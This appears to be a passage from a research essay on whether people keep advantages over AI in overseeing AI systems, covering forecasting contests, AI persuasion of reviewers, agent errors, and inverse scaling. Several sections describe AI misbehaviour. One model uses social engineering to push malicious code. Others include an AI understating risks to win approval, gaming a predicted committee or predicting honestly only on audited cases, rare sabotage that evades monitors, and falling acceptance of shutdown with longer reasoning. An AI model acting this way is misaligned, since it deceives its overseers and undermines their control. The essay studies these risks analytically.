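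| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots made no visible progress over the first four seasons, but the gap had almost disappeared by the next contest. An observer in mid-2025, before that contest, could reasonably have concluded that forecasting resists scaling.

The Pros' summer lead was far too small to be statistically significant, but the published p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could have a modest real advantage. The best individuals may still be ahead of the best single bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone, a bot was in first place on 20 August and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an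 AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at political forecasting. But if AI were about to overtake people, the scores would look the same at this point.

### Problems with the comparison

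Developers can test a forecasting system much faster on events that have already happened, but the answers may leak. The model's training data may include the outcome. If the model can search the web, a page that seems to date from before the event may include a later update. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt papers that claim AI has matched superforecasters on past events. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem by using questions about events that haven't happened yet.

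ForecastBench has a different weakness, because its superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer models that answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, but the institute itself admits that the comparison gets less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Metaculus found a near-tie without such an adjustment, which makes the overall conclusion more believable.

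Forecasters can also score well by copying the market price. On market questions, ForecastBench supplies the price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 sets of forecasts against that market. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The two that came closest to beating it were from Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price.

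ForecastBench's own baseline models, which have no search tools, scored 68.1 on a 100-point index when given the market price and 51.5 without it. Answering 50% to every question would score 50, and repeating the market price would score 70.9. Most of the models' apparent skill therefore came from the traders who set the price.

Spotting what the market has missed may resist scaling more than forecasting in general does. Vaticinus Research, a forecasting firm, reported in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) that leading models added almost no information to the market price from 2024 to 2026, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. But this comparison rests on a single round of human forecasts, and in Dominus's analysis Cassi's system improved on the market slightly more than the superforecasters did. The question matters for oversight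 because no market sets a price on an AI system's confidential plan, so an overseer would need forecasts that are good without a market price to draw on.

These contests differ most from an overseer's problem in their time span. Every question in the spring Metaculus tournament resolved within about five months. ForecastBench has existed only since 2024, so the forecasts it had scored by mid-2026 covered at most about two years. Half of its market questions also had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled.

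Skill at forecasting a few months ahead may not carry over to longer periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of their questions had resolved, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But both underestimated progress in AI, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated it more. Forecasts made only a year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks, though 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. The two exercises involved different people and benchmarks, so the time span may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

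### Why ten-year forecasts teach so little

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals, meaning that when they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Gardner and Tetlock attribute this to the forecasters' habit of making explicit predictions and revising them in response to quick, clear feedback. Someone who predicts tomorrow's weather every day gets about 3,650 results in ten years, while someone who predicts events ten years away waits that long for the first result, and by then it may be hard to remember why the forecast seemed sensible. AI developers face the same delay, and few models stay in use for even two years.

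Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* examined past forecasting exercises and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with. A well-designed new study would take at least ten years to produce its first results.

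Developers could train a model only on text written before 2016, ask it thousands of questions about the following decade and score the answers immediately, which is not possible with human forecasters. Any later text in the training data would spoil the test. The results would also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would, because one pandemic or war can determine the correct answers to hundreds of them.

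Even after the period a forecast covers has ended, a single outcome reveals little about how likely a rare event was. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or almost nothing. At 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding one for all 25 years (0.95²⁵).

The Brier score makes this problem worse. If a disaster has a 1% chance, a forecaster who correctly says 1% averages 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible averages 0.0100. The second forecaster would look just as good for decades. In 1997 Tetlock's nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters at 13%. The specialists got better scores because there was no attack, but an attack would have reversed the ranking. For extreme risks, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic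 score, which heavily penalises anyone who gives a tiny probability to something that then happens.

We therefore don't know whether people or AI are better at forecasting ten years ahead. The best human evidence comes from 47 people and two topics, and today's models can't take the same test because their training data includes the outcomes. People also disagree with each other about long-run questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that experts were more worried than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's view.

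### Approving a plan with distant effects

Suppose a water company's AI system proposes ending routine pipe inspections and repairing only the pipes it predicts will fail. A manager has to approve or reject the plan now. It would save the company money in the first year, but if the system can't detect slow corrosion, serious failures might begin in year eight, long after the inspectors have left.

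The manager has not been shown to predict year eight better than the AI, but the AI's tournament results don't justify trusting its prediction either, because tournaments reward accuracy and a system seeking approval for its plan has an incentive to understate the risks. The manager could ask a separate AI system and several people to forecast independently. In Tetlock's long-range data, averaging people's forecasts helped most at 25 years.

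To decide, the manager needs to know how likely serious failures are with the plan and without it. Tetlock and colleagues similarly argue that governments would learn more from a forecast of how sanctions would change the risk of an Iranian bomb than from a forecast of the overall risk. Forecasts that compare two options are even harder to learn from, because people only see the outcome of the option they choose. If the company ends inspections everywhere, it will never find out what the inspectors would have caught.

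If the plan adds a 2% chance of a serious failure each year, the added risk over ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. People tend to underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate. In Tetlock's data, most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years gave it a lower chance over longer periods than this formula implies. Using the formula corrects that mistake, but the 2% annual estimate is still a guess.

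The manager can rely less on long-range forecasts by changing the plan so that evidence arrives sooner. The company could keep inspecting a randomly chosen tenth of its pipes. The AI and the human reviewers would each predict how much corrosion the inspectors will find there in the next six months. If the AI's prediction were badly wrong, the company would have a good reason to stop. An accurate prediction would be weaker evidence, since the dangerous corrosion may develop later, but the company would still have inspectors who could find it and take over again. If a plan can't be tried on a small scale or reversed, the manager has to rely on long-range forecasts, which neither people nor AI have shown they can make reliably.

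## Social context and human values

Claims that humans have an advantage in social matters rest partly on local knowledge. For example, a manager at a water company may be no better than an AI system at forecasting corrosion, but may know that one crew signs off pipes without digging them up. The claims also rest on the ideas that people read each other better than AI does, and that only people can settle what people value. AI could catch up at reading people and knowing a workplace, because both are skills. Settling values is partly a question of authority, which AI wouldn't gain through skill alone.

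### Reading people

AI overtook people on written tests of emotional understanding some time ago. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave six models five standard tests, which ask, for example, what someone in a given situation is likely to feel. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern when it compared five chatbots with 276 people on choosing how to act in social situations. Three of the chatbots did significantly better than the people.

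Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared language models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat them at recognising hints, false beliefs and misdirection, but did worse at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker offends someone without realising it. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker didn't know but tended not to commit to an answer.

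A model may also pass such tests because it has seen many like them. In a classic version, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the question is what someone who finds the bag will think is inside. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate, although the popcorn was visible. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from its mistake. But a high score on a published test is weak evidence until a model does equally well on altered versions.

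Even a fair written test leaves out much of what an overseer needs. Its writers have summarized the relevant facts in a few sentences and already decided which answer is right. A manager who suspects an engineer is playing down a failed safety test may have to notice a hesitation that nobody has described.

### AI as a persuader

Persuading someone seems to require a good sense of what they think, and researchers can measure whether an attempt worked. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further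 AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No individual debater or member of the public did better than the AI average.

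AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human length and speed, the lead disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinion.

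So AI's win doesn't show that it reads people better. But reading people gave the debaters no advantage either, since they only tied with AI at equal speed. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions changed minds no more than when they relied on facts. All of this took place in text between strangers, and people may do better face to face or with someone they know.

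The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. After chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic. Like the charity study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the experiment didn't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interest. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that such small gifts predict larger decisions.

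When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

AI also has much less influence when people haven't agreed to a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. The covert result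 reflects how rarely people discuss economic policy with a chatbot as well as how well the chatbot argued when they did, so it doesn't show that covert arguments are weak once someone reads them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds little sign of effective AI persuasion in politics. In one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the campaign's chatbots, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand voters targeted. Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion easy because the participants have volunteered to pay attention. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

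### When the listener is the overseer

Overseers have less protection than voters because they can't ignore the AI. A reviewer has to read a coding agent's explanation of what it did, often at length, which is much more like the experiments than like receiving a campaign text. The effect fades within months, but that doesn't help much if the reviewer approves the agent's request the same afternoon. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that used social engineering during a cybersecurity test to try to get a real maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

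Persuading an overseer isn't always harmful. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. A reviewer who changes their mind because an agent points to a real flaw is doing the job well. But people may not be able to tell good reasons from bad ones. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

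Experts may defer to an AI agent without noticing. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption with 50 analysts, who used an agent to analyse data and advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end a programme. The analysts made four analytical decisions, such as whether to give every farm equal weight. For each decision, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

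The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that analysts who had already taken the opposite side switched in 60% of cases. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had no statistically significant effect by itself, but the coin tosses on the earlier decisions may have largely shaped that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

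Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake and the analysts had little reason to resist. Wright points out that they also had no experience of farming. They might have objected more to a bad option, or to any option in a field they knew well. But many oversight decisions are close calls too. If 20 reviewers each use the same model to decide whether an ambiguous test result is worrying, their agreement may reflect only the model's initial leaning.

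Warnings may help if they are specific. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covers 60 UK policy issues and finds that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, while a simple label had little effect. Reviewers already know that they are reading AI output, so they would learn nothing new from a label. A developer could instead warn them that the system may be arguing for its own approval. But people don't always resist influence they recognise. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked stocks with advice from an AI, and some who recognised its influence still moved towards its ranking.

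Slowing the AI down removed its lead over human persuaders in the debates, and could also give overseers more time to think of objections. But at the slower pace, a 3,000-word case for releasing a model would take about 84 minutes to arrive, compared with perhaps 12 minutes to read at normal speed. A developer might accept that delay for a few major decisions, but not for every session of a coding agent.

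### Local facts and unwritten rules

Anthropic's experiments with an AI shopkeeper show how an agent can go wrong when it lacks the background that colleagues share. In the first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For phase two, reported in December 2025, Anthropic switched to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the shopkeeper, called Claudius, a customer database, a web browser and constant access to what each item had cost.

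Claudius became much better at finding products, setting prices and completing sales, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It still needed human help in some odd situations. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius was ready to go ahead until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a security job at $10 an hour. That was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

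A vote to name the shop's AI manager also went wrong. One employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had backed one name. Claudius accepted the claim, then confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive.

Only some of these mistakes come from a lack of local knowledge. The onion law and the minimum wage are public, so Claudius could have looked them up if it had recognised the need to check. The limits on its authority were a local fact that Anthropic could have put in its instructions. Claudius would have had reason to doubt the vote if it had known that employees enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper, but it could also have asked for proof. More information wouldn't fix many of the problems if, as Anthropic suspects, they came from training the models to be helpful, which made them behave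 like a friend who wants to be nice.

Procedures helped more than supervision by another AI. Anthropic instructed Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, which made its offers less generous but more realistic. Discounts fell by about 80% after the AI manager, Seymour Cash, arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The employee who knew about the onion law caught a mistake that both had missed.

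The shop had no human shopkeeper for comparison, and Anthropic has released much stronger models since, so we can't use these results to estimate the size of today's gap. They do suggest that the gap could close if models are given information they can't get from training, such as a note in the customer database that a particular customer likes to play tricks.

People may keep an advantage on matters that colleagues deliberately leave out of the record, such as the crew's false sign-offs at the water company, which someone might mention over lunch but never in an email. Only people who work there have that advantage. A contractor in another country who rates AI output may know less about the office than an agent that has read its messages.

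### Who decides what people value

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who proposed combining human and AI ratings, give a reason for involving people that doesn't depend on skill. They originally described people as "definitionally" more accurate than AI about human values. After a critic objected, they explained that people can be wrong about their own values, especially under time pressure, and that they had meant only that people are by definition the source of information about human values, however hard it is to obtain. If no one would endorse an AI system's action even under the best conditions for thinking it over, the action isn't in line with human values.

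They give the example of writing a constitution, a set of principles for an AI system to follow. Carefully selected people would discuss a series of questions, and the AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how it would apply the draft in different scenarios. The people would then criticise the draft, perhaps because it missed an exception they had forgotten to mention. The AI could push back where their criticisms contradicted what they had said before.

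The critic, an Alignment Forum commenter called Charlie, replied that people aren't consistent enough for this to work. Their conclusions can change with the order in which they read things or how an argument is framed, and careful deliberation isn't obviously truer to them than a snap judgment. Charlie would rather have AI learn a notion of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict its verdict and use the prediction as feedback, and the committee wouldn't need to meet if the prediction was accurate.

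Bridgers and colleagues argue that people would have to check whether the prediction was accurate, although they could check less once it had proved reliable. The checks would have to continue because people's values change.

As far as accuracy is concerned, this answer supports occasional meetings, not a meeting for every decision. Suppose an AI predicts a committee's verdicts on 1,000 proposals, and the committee meets to consider 100 of them chosen at random. If all 100 predictions match the committee's verdicts, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because an AI with a 3% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right (0.97¹⁰⁰). The committee has considered only a tenth of the proposals, but up to about 30 of the 1,000 predictions could still be wrong. The check also fails if the AI can tell which proposals the committee will consider and predicts honestly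 only on those.

Charlie's point about inconsistency is also a problem for the predicted committee. If the verdict depends on who sits on the committee, what they read and how long they talk, someone has to decide which version to simulate. That decision is partly about values, so the AI can't settle it just by predicting more accurately.

Charlie also argued that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one. That may be true of threats and flattery, but an AI can consult a predicted committee as often as it likes. Suppose the AI has a bad proposal, and each wording of it has a 1% chance of approval. A real committee that sees one wording will probably reject it. If the AI can try 500 wordings on the predicted committee, and their chances are independent, at least one will pass more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). If the AI then showed that wording to the real committee,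 and the prediction was accurate, the real committee would approve it too. A developer would therefore have to limit the AI's search as well as test the predictions.

Human involvement also matters for legitimacy. If a hospital's AI could predict with certainty that a patient would agree to an operation, the surgeon would still have to ask, because only the patient's actual agreement gives the surgeon permission. Similarly, a perfectly accurate poll can't put anyone in office. Charlie's argument shows that a meeting might provide no new information, but it doesn't show that the AI may act without one. Bridgers and colleagues mostly defend human involvement as a way to verify what the AI has learned, but their conclusion is easier to defend on grounds of legitimacy, because the AI would still need people's permission even if it could predict their answer perfectly.

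Legitimacy doesn't require people to decide everything themselves. Patients can leave instructions for treatment they may be too ill to discuss, and voters let officials make most decisions for them. People could similarly authorise an AI to act on predicted verdicts in routine cases, as long as they could withdraw that permission. But the permission has to come from people entitled to give it. Raters hired and trained by a developer can tell it about their own values, but they have no obvious authority to consent for everyone the system affects.

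A real committee's approval also loses some of its value if the AI has talked its members into it. When the AI disputes criticism of a draft constitution, it may help people notice a contradiction, or it may lead them to adopt its view and later remember that view as their own. Many of the analysts seem to have done the latter. The committee could guard against this by having each member write down a verdict before hearing from the AI. Anyone reviewing the constitution could then see which judgments had changed and ask the members why.

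## Rare and misleading training data

Some knowledge never reaches a model's training data, such as what a water company's crew mentions over lunch. Other knowledge appears only a handful of times, and some common patterns in the data are misleading. People could have an advantage over models wherever few records exist. Where the data is misleading, people's advantage could grow as models scale, because a larger model may learn a bad pattern more thoroughly.

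### Facts that few documents mention

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in training. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They asked models thousands of such questions without letting them look anything up. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

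Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare facts because the questions are harder. They trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on facts that many documents had covered but barely changed on rare facts, which the model had mostly failed to learn even with the documents. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rarest facts, so those questions weren't harder. They had the text in front of them, though, so the result doesn't show that people remember rare facts better.

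Accuracy on rare facts rose by about the same amount each time a model became ten times larger:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of parameters)

Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend line to human accuracy and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to reach it, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵. Even the lower figure is about 5,700 times the size of BLOOM-176B. The estimate extrapolates from models that differed in size by a factor of about 300, and assumes that developers change only model size. Collecting more web text seemed unlikely to help much, because facts that were rare in one collection were usually rare in the others.

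### Search and synthetic data

Models don't need to memorize facts they can look up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose most on questions about rare facts. A simple search program that picked three Wikipedia paragraphs also helped most on these questions, though it was slightly worse at finding text about obscure subjects. Many current agents can search the web, so we can infer little from the extrapolation about which questions they can answer.

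The agent still has to recognise that it should check. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper had a web browser but was still ready to sign an illegal contract for onions. The agent may also have to reason about what it finds. Earlier research on rare knowledge mostly tested recall, according to *CoLoTa* (2025), which instead tests commonsense reasoning about obscure subjects. A model might have learned that nobody owned a bicycle in the twelfth century but fail to apply this to a little-known bishop from that time.

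Developers can also have AI write extra training examples, known as synthetic data. In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, Claude Sonnet 5 did this successfully within three days. A shortage of examples may not last long once someone has described the failure. Synthetic data can include thousands of variations on a known case, but it is much less useful for a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

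The same limit probably applies to languages with little written text. A model can apply some of what it learned in English, and translation can provide more training data. But a local euphemism for a drug, or a threat that only people from one area would understand, may have no English equivalent. A fluent speaker could recognise danger that an AI monitor misses, even if the monitor does well on general tests in that language.

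### Why rare failures matter to overseers

Overseers are often looking for behavior that has rarely happened. If an agent sabotages its work in one session in 100,000, a million recorded sessions will contain about ten examples. Ten examples are very little data for training a monitor and too few to test one properly. A monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still have a 6% chance of catching all ten (0.75¹⁰).

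If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, human reviewers will have to find the ten real cases among about 10,000 false alarms. Red-teamers can stage more sabotage to improve the monitor, but the staged cases will resemble what they have already imagined. People would be especially valuable if they could read about one incident and recognise a different one with the same motive.

### The economic argument about learning efficiency

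Some economists argue that people will keep an advantage in work like this because they learn from far fewer examples than AI does. Teaching an AI system a new task is expensive, but developers can then copy the skill cheaply. AI would therefore take over tasks that recur in similar form, while people would keep those with few examples and a lot of context. For instance, learning that one engineer tends to play down problems helps little in judging the next one.

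Suppose that training an AI system to investigate a certain kind of incident costs as much as having people investigate 10,000 of them, and that running the system costs almost nothing. The training pays for itself in about ten weeks if there are 50,000 incidents a year, but takes 200 years to do so if there are 50.

But a developer worried about a catastrophe might pay for training that never recovers its cost. The developer may not even need to retrain the model, because models can also learn from examples in a prompt. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Without examples, some models gave too much weight to sleep and stress and too little to hours of study, the best predictor. All the models became more accurate when the prompt included the habits and grades of eight or sixteen other students.

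Larger models also learn more from the same training text. On the best-documented questions, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters. These results show that learning efficiency can improve, but not how much it improves each year. Reductions in training computation don't show this either, because a developer who halves the computation needed for a given score may still need just as many examples. A direct test would be to give successive models the same unfamiliar task and count how many examples each needs to match a person.

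### Hindsight neglect and the Inverse Scaling Prize

Learning from a few examples is risky because several different rules may fit all of them. This was one cause of failure in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe the 11 winners from 99 entries. All 11 won third prizes, because none demonstrated serious enough real-world consequences for a higher one. Most of the tasks are easy for people, and human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers they sampled from each. McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

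- Memorised text overrides an instruction. When asked to end a quotation with "heavy", larger models still completed "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder".
- The model imitates mistakes in its training data, such as a common error in logic.
- The model does an easier task than the one it was given. Asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, larger models tended to choose "dog".
- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

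In hindsight neglect, the clearest case of misleading examples, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt starts with ten solved examples like those in the first two rows below and ends with a question like the one in the third row. A bet's expected value is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For the first bet, it is 0.91 × (−900) + 0.09 × 5 = −$818.55.

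| Bet | Expected value | Outcome | Right to take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% chance of losing $900, 9% chance of winning $5 | −$818.55 | Lost $900 | No |
| 30% chance of losing $5, 70% chance of winning $250 | +$173.50 | Won $250 | Yes |
| 94% chance of losing $50, 6% chance of winning $5 | −$46.70 | Won $5 | No |

In all ten solved examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. A model could therefore judge them correctly by either the odds or the outcome. The two rules give different answers only on the final question, where a bad bet wins. Small models answered at random, while many larger ones had learned to follow the outcome and were consistently wrong.

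An AI system that reviews safety decisions could make the same mistake. Suppose it learns from ten past releases in which all the careless companies had accidents and none of the careful ones did. It might then approve of a company that skipped its tests but avoided an accident by luck.

### Reversals in larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, soon tested the winning tasks on PaLM, a Google model whose largest version used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Accuracy on hindsight neglect fell and then recovered as PaLM grew:

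| Parameters | Accuracy on hindsight neglect |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% |
| 62 billion | 44.8% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% |

Six of the 11 tasks followed this U-shape, one improved throughout, and four kept getting worse. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the trends on those four flat or U-shaped. Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can't do either the real task or the easier one that resembles it, medium-sized models learn the easier task, and large models learn to ignore it.

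OpenAI's models showed a similar reversal. Accuracy on hindsight neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. By 2025, most of the models Gema and colleagues tested were nearly perfect at it. Anyone who had relied on the early decline to keep this task for people would have been wrong within one or two model generations.

McKenzie and colleagues note that the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on three of the U-shaped tasks, including the one about quotations.

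### When longer reasoning hurts

Models can also do worse when they use more computation to answer a question. Gema and colleagues told models that they had a board game and a video game, added irrelevant details such as a 13% chance that the games were imported, and asked how many games there were. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 without extended reasoning. After reasoning at length, it treated the 13 as relevant, multiplied it by 2 and answered 26. Across many such puzzles, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and irrelevant remarks about philosophy had little effect on any model.

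Longer reasoning also changed some of the models' answers about safety. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and answers to most other safety questions showed no clear trend. Questionnaire answers may not predict what a model would do, but a developer who tested Sonnet 4 only with short reasoning would have missed the change.

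*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that when the prompt contained distracting text, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy in every model and benchmark it tested. Without distracting text, the relationship was mixed. This could be a problem for agents that search the web, because searches often return pages that are related to a question but don't help answer it. However, the experiment only compared the longer and shorter answers among five sampled for each question. A model may write more because it is already confused, in which case cutting its reasoning short wouldn't help. Gema and colleagues partly avoided this ambiguity by also setting the amount of reasoning in advance.

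Training may remove the effect. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that rewarding audio models for the quality of their reasoning, as well as for correct answers, made longer reasoning improve their performance instead of hurting it.

### Inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks

The prize tasks were designed to expose failures, but inverse scaling also occurs on standard tests. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 1,485 benchmark problems to 31 open models. On 115 of them (7.7%), small models beat large ones by an average of 28 percentage points. Hakim attributed this to long-winded answers and asked seven of the models to be brief. On the 115 problems, the large models' accuracy rose by 26 points and the small models' fell by 3, which cut the gap from 44 points to 15.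 The gap didn't shrink on a reading test where the answer depended on several sentences.

Hakim chose problems on which large models had done unusually badly, so some of this improvement might have appeared with any new prompt. Large models are usually more accurate, so this selection could even explain why they overtook the small ones on two of the five benchmarks. Comparing the brief prompt with a reworded prompt that had no length limit would help show how much brevity contributed.

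*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. The study compared pairs of models from the same family on particular kinds of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), the smaller model got at least five more questions right overall. Comparing several images taken from different viewpoints was a problem in all four model families. In one family, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 84% of jigsaw questions and one with 30 billion solved 60%, although the larger model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

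Most of these cases look like local dips in accuracy. Saxena and colleagues found that the smallest model in a family beat the largest in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Asking the models to reason step by step eliminated three quarters of the 375 cases, partly because the smaller models got worse. A company could lose accuracy on one kind of image by moving up one model size, but these results give little reason to expect people's advantage over models to grow with scale.

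### Forecasts when fast growth stops

More worryingly, more capable models can also be worse at forecasting rare events. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, showed models the rising phase of simulated epidemics and asked for a range of possible case numbers later on. In each simulation, a public-health measure eventually brought cases down. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62 (−1 would mean that every more capable model did worse). In series with steady instead of accelerating growth, the correlation was +0.61, despite the same kind of sudden drop.

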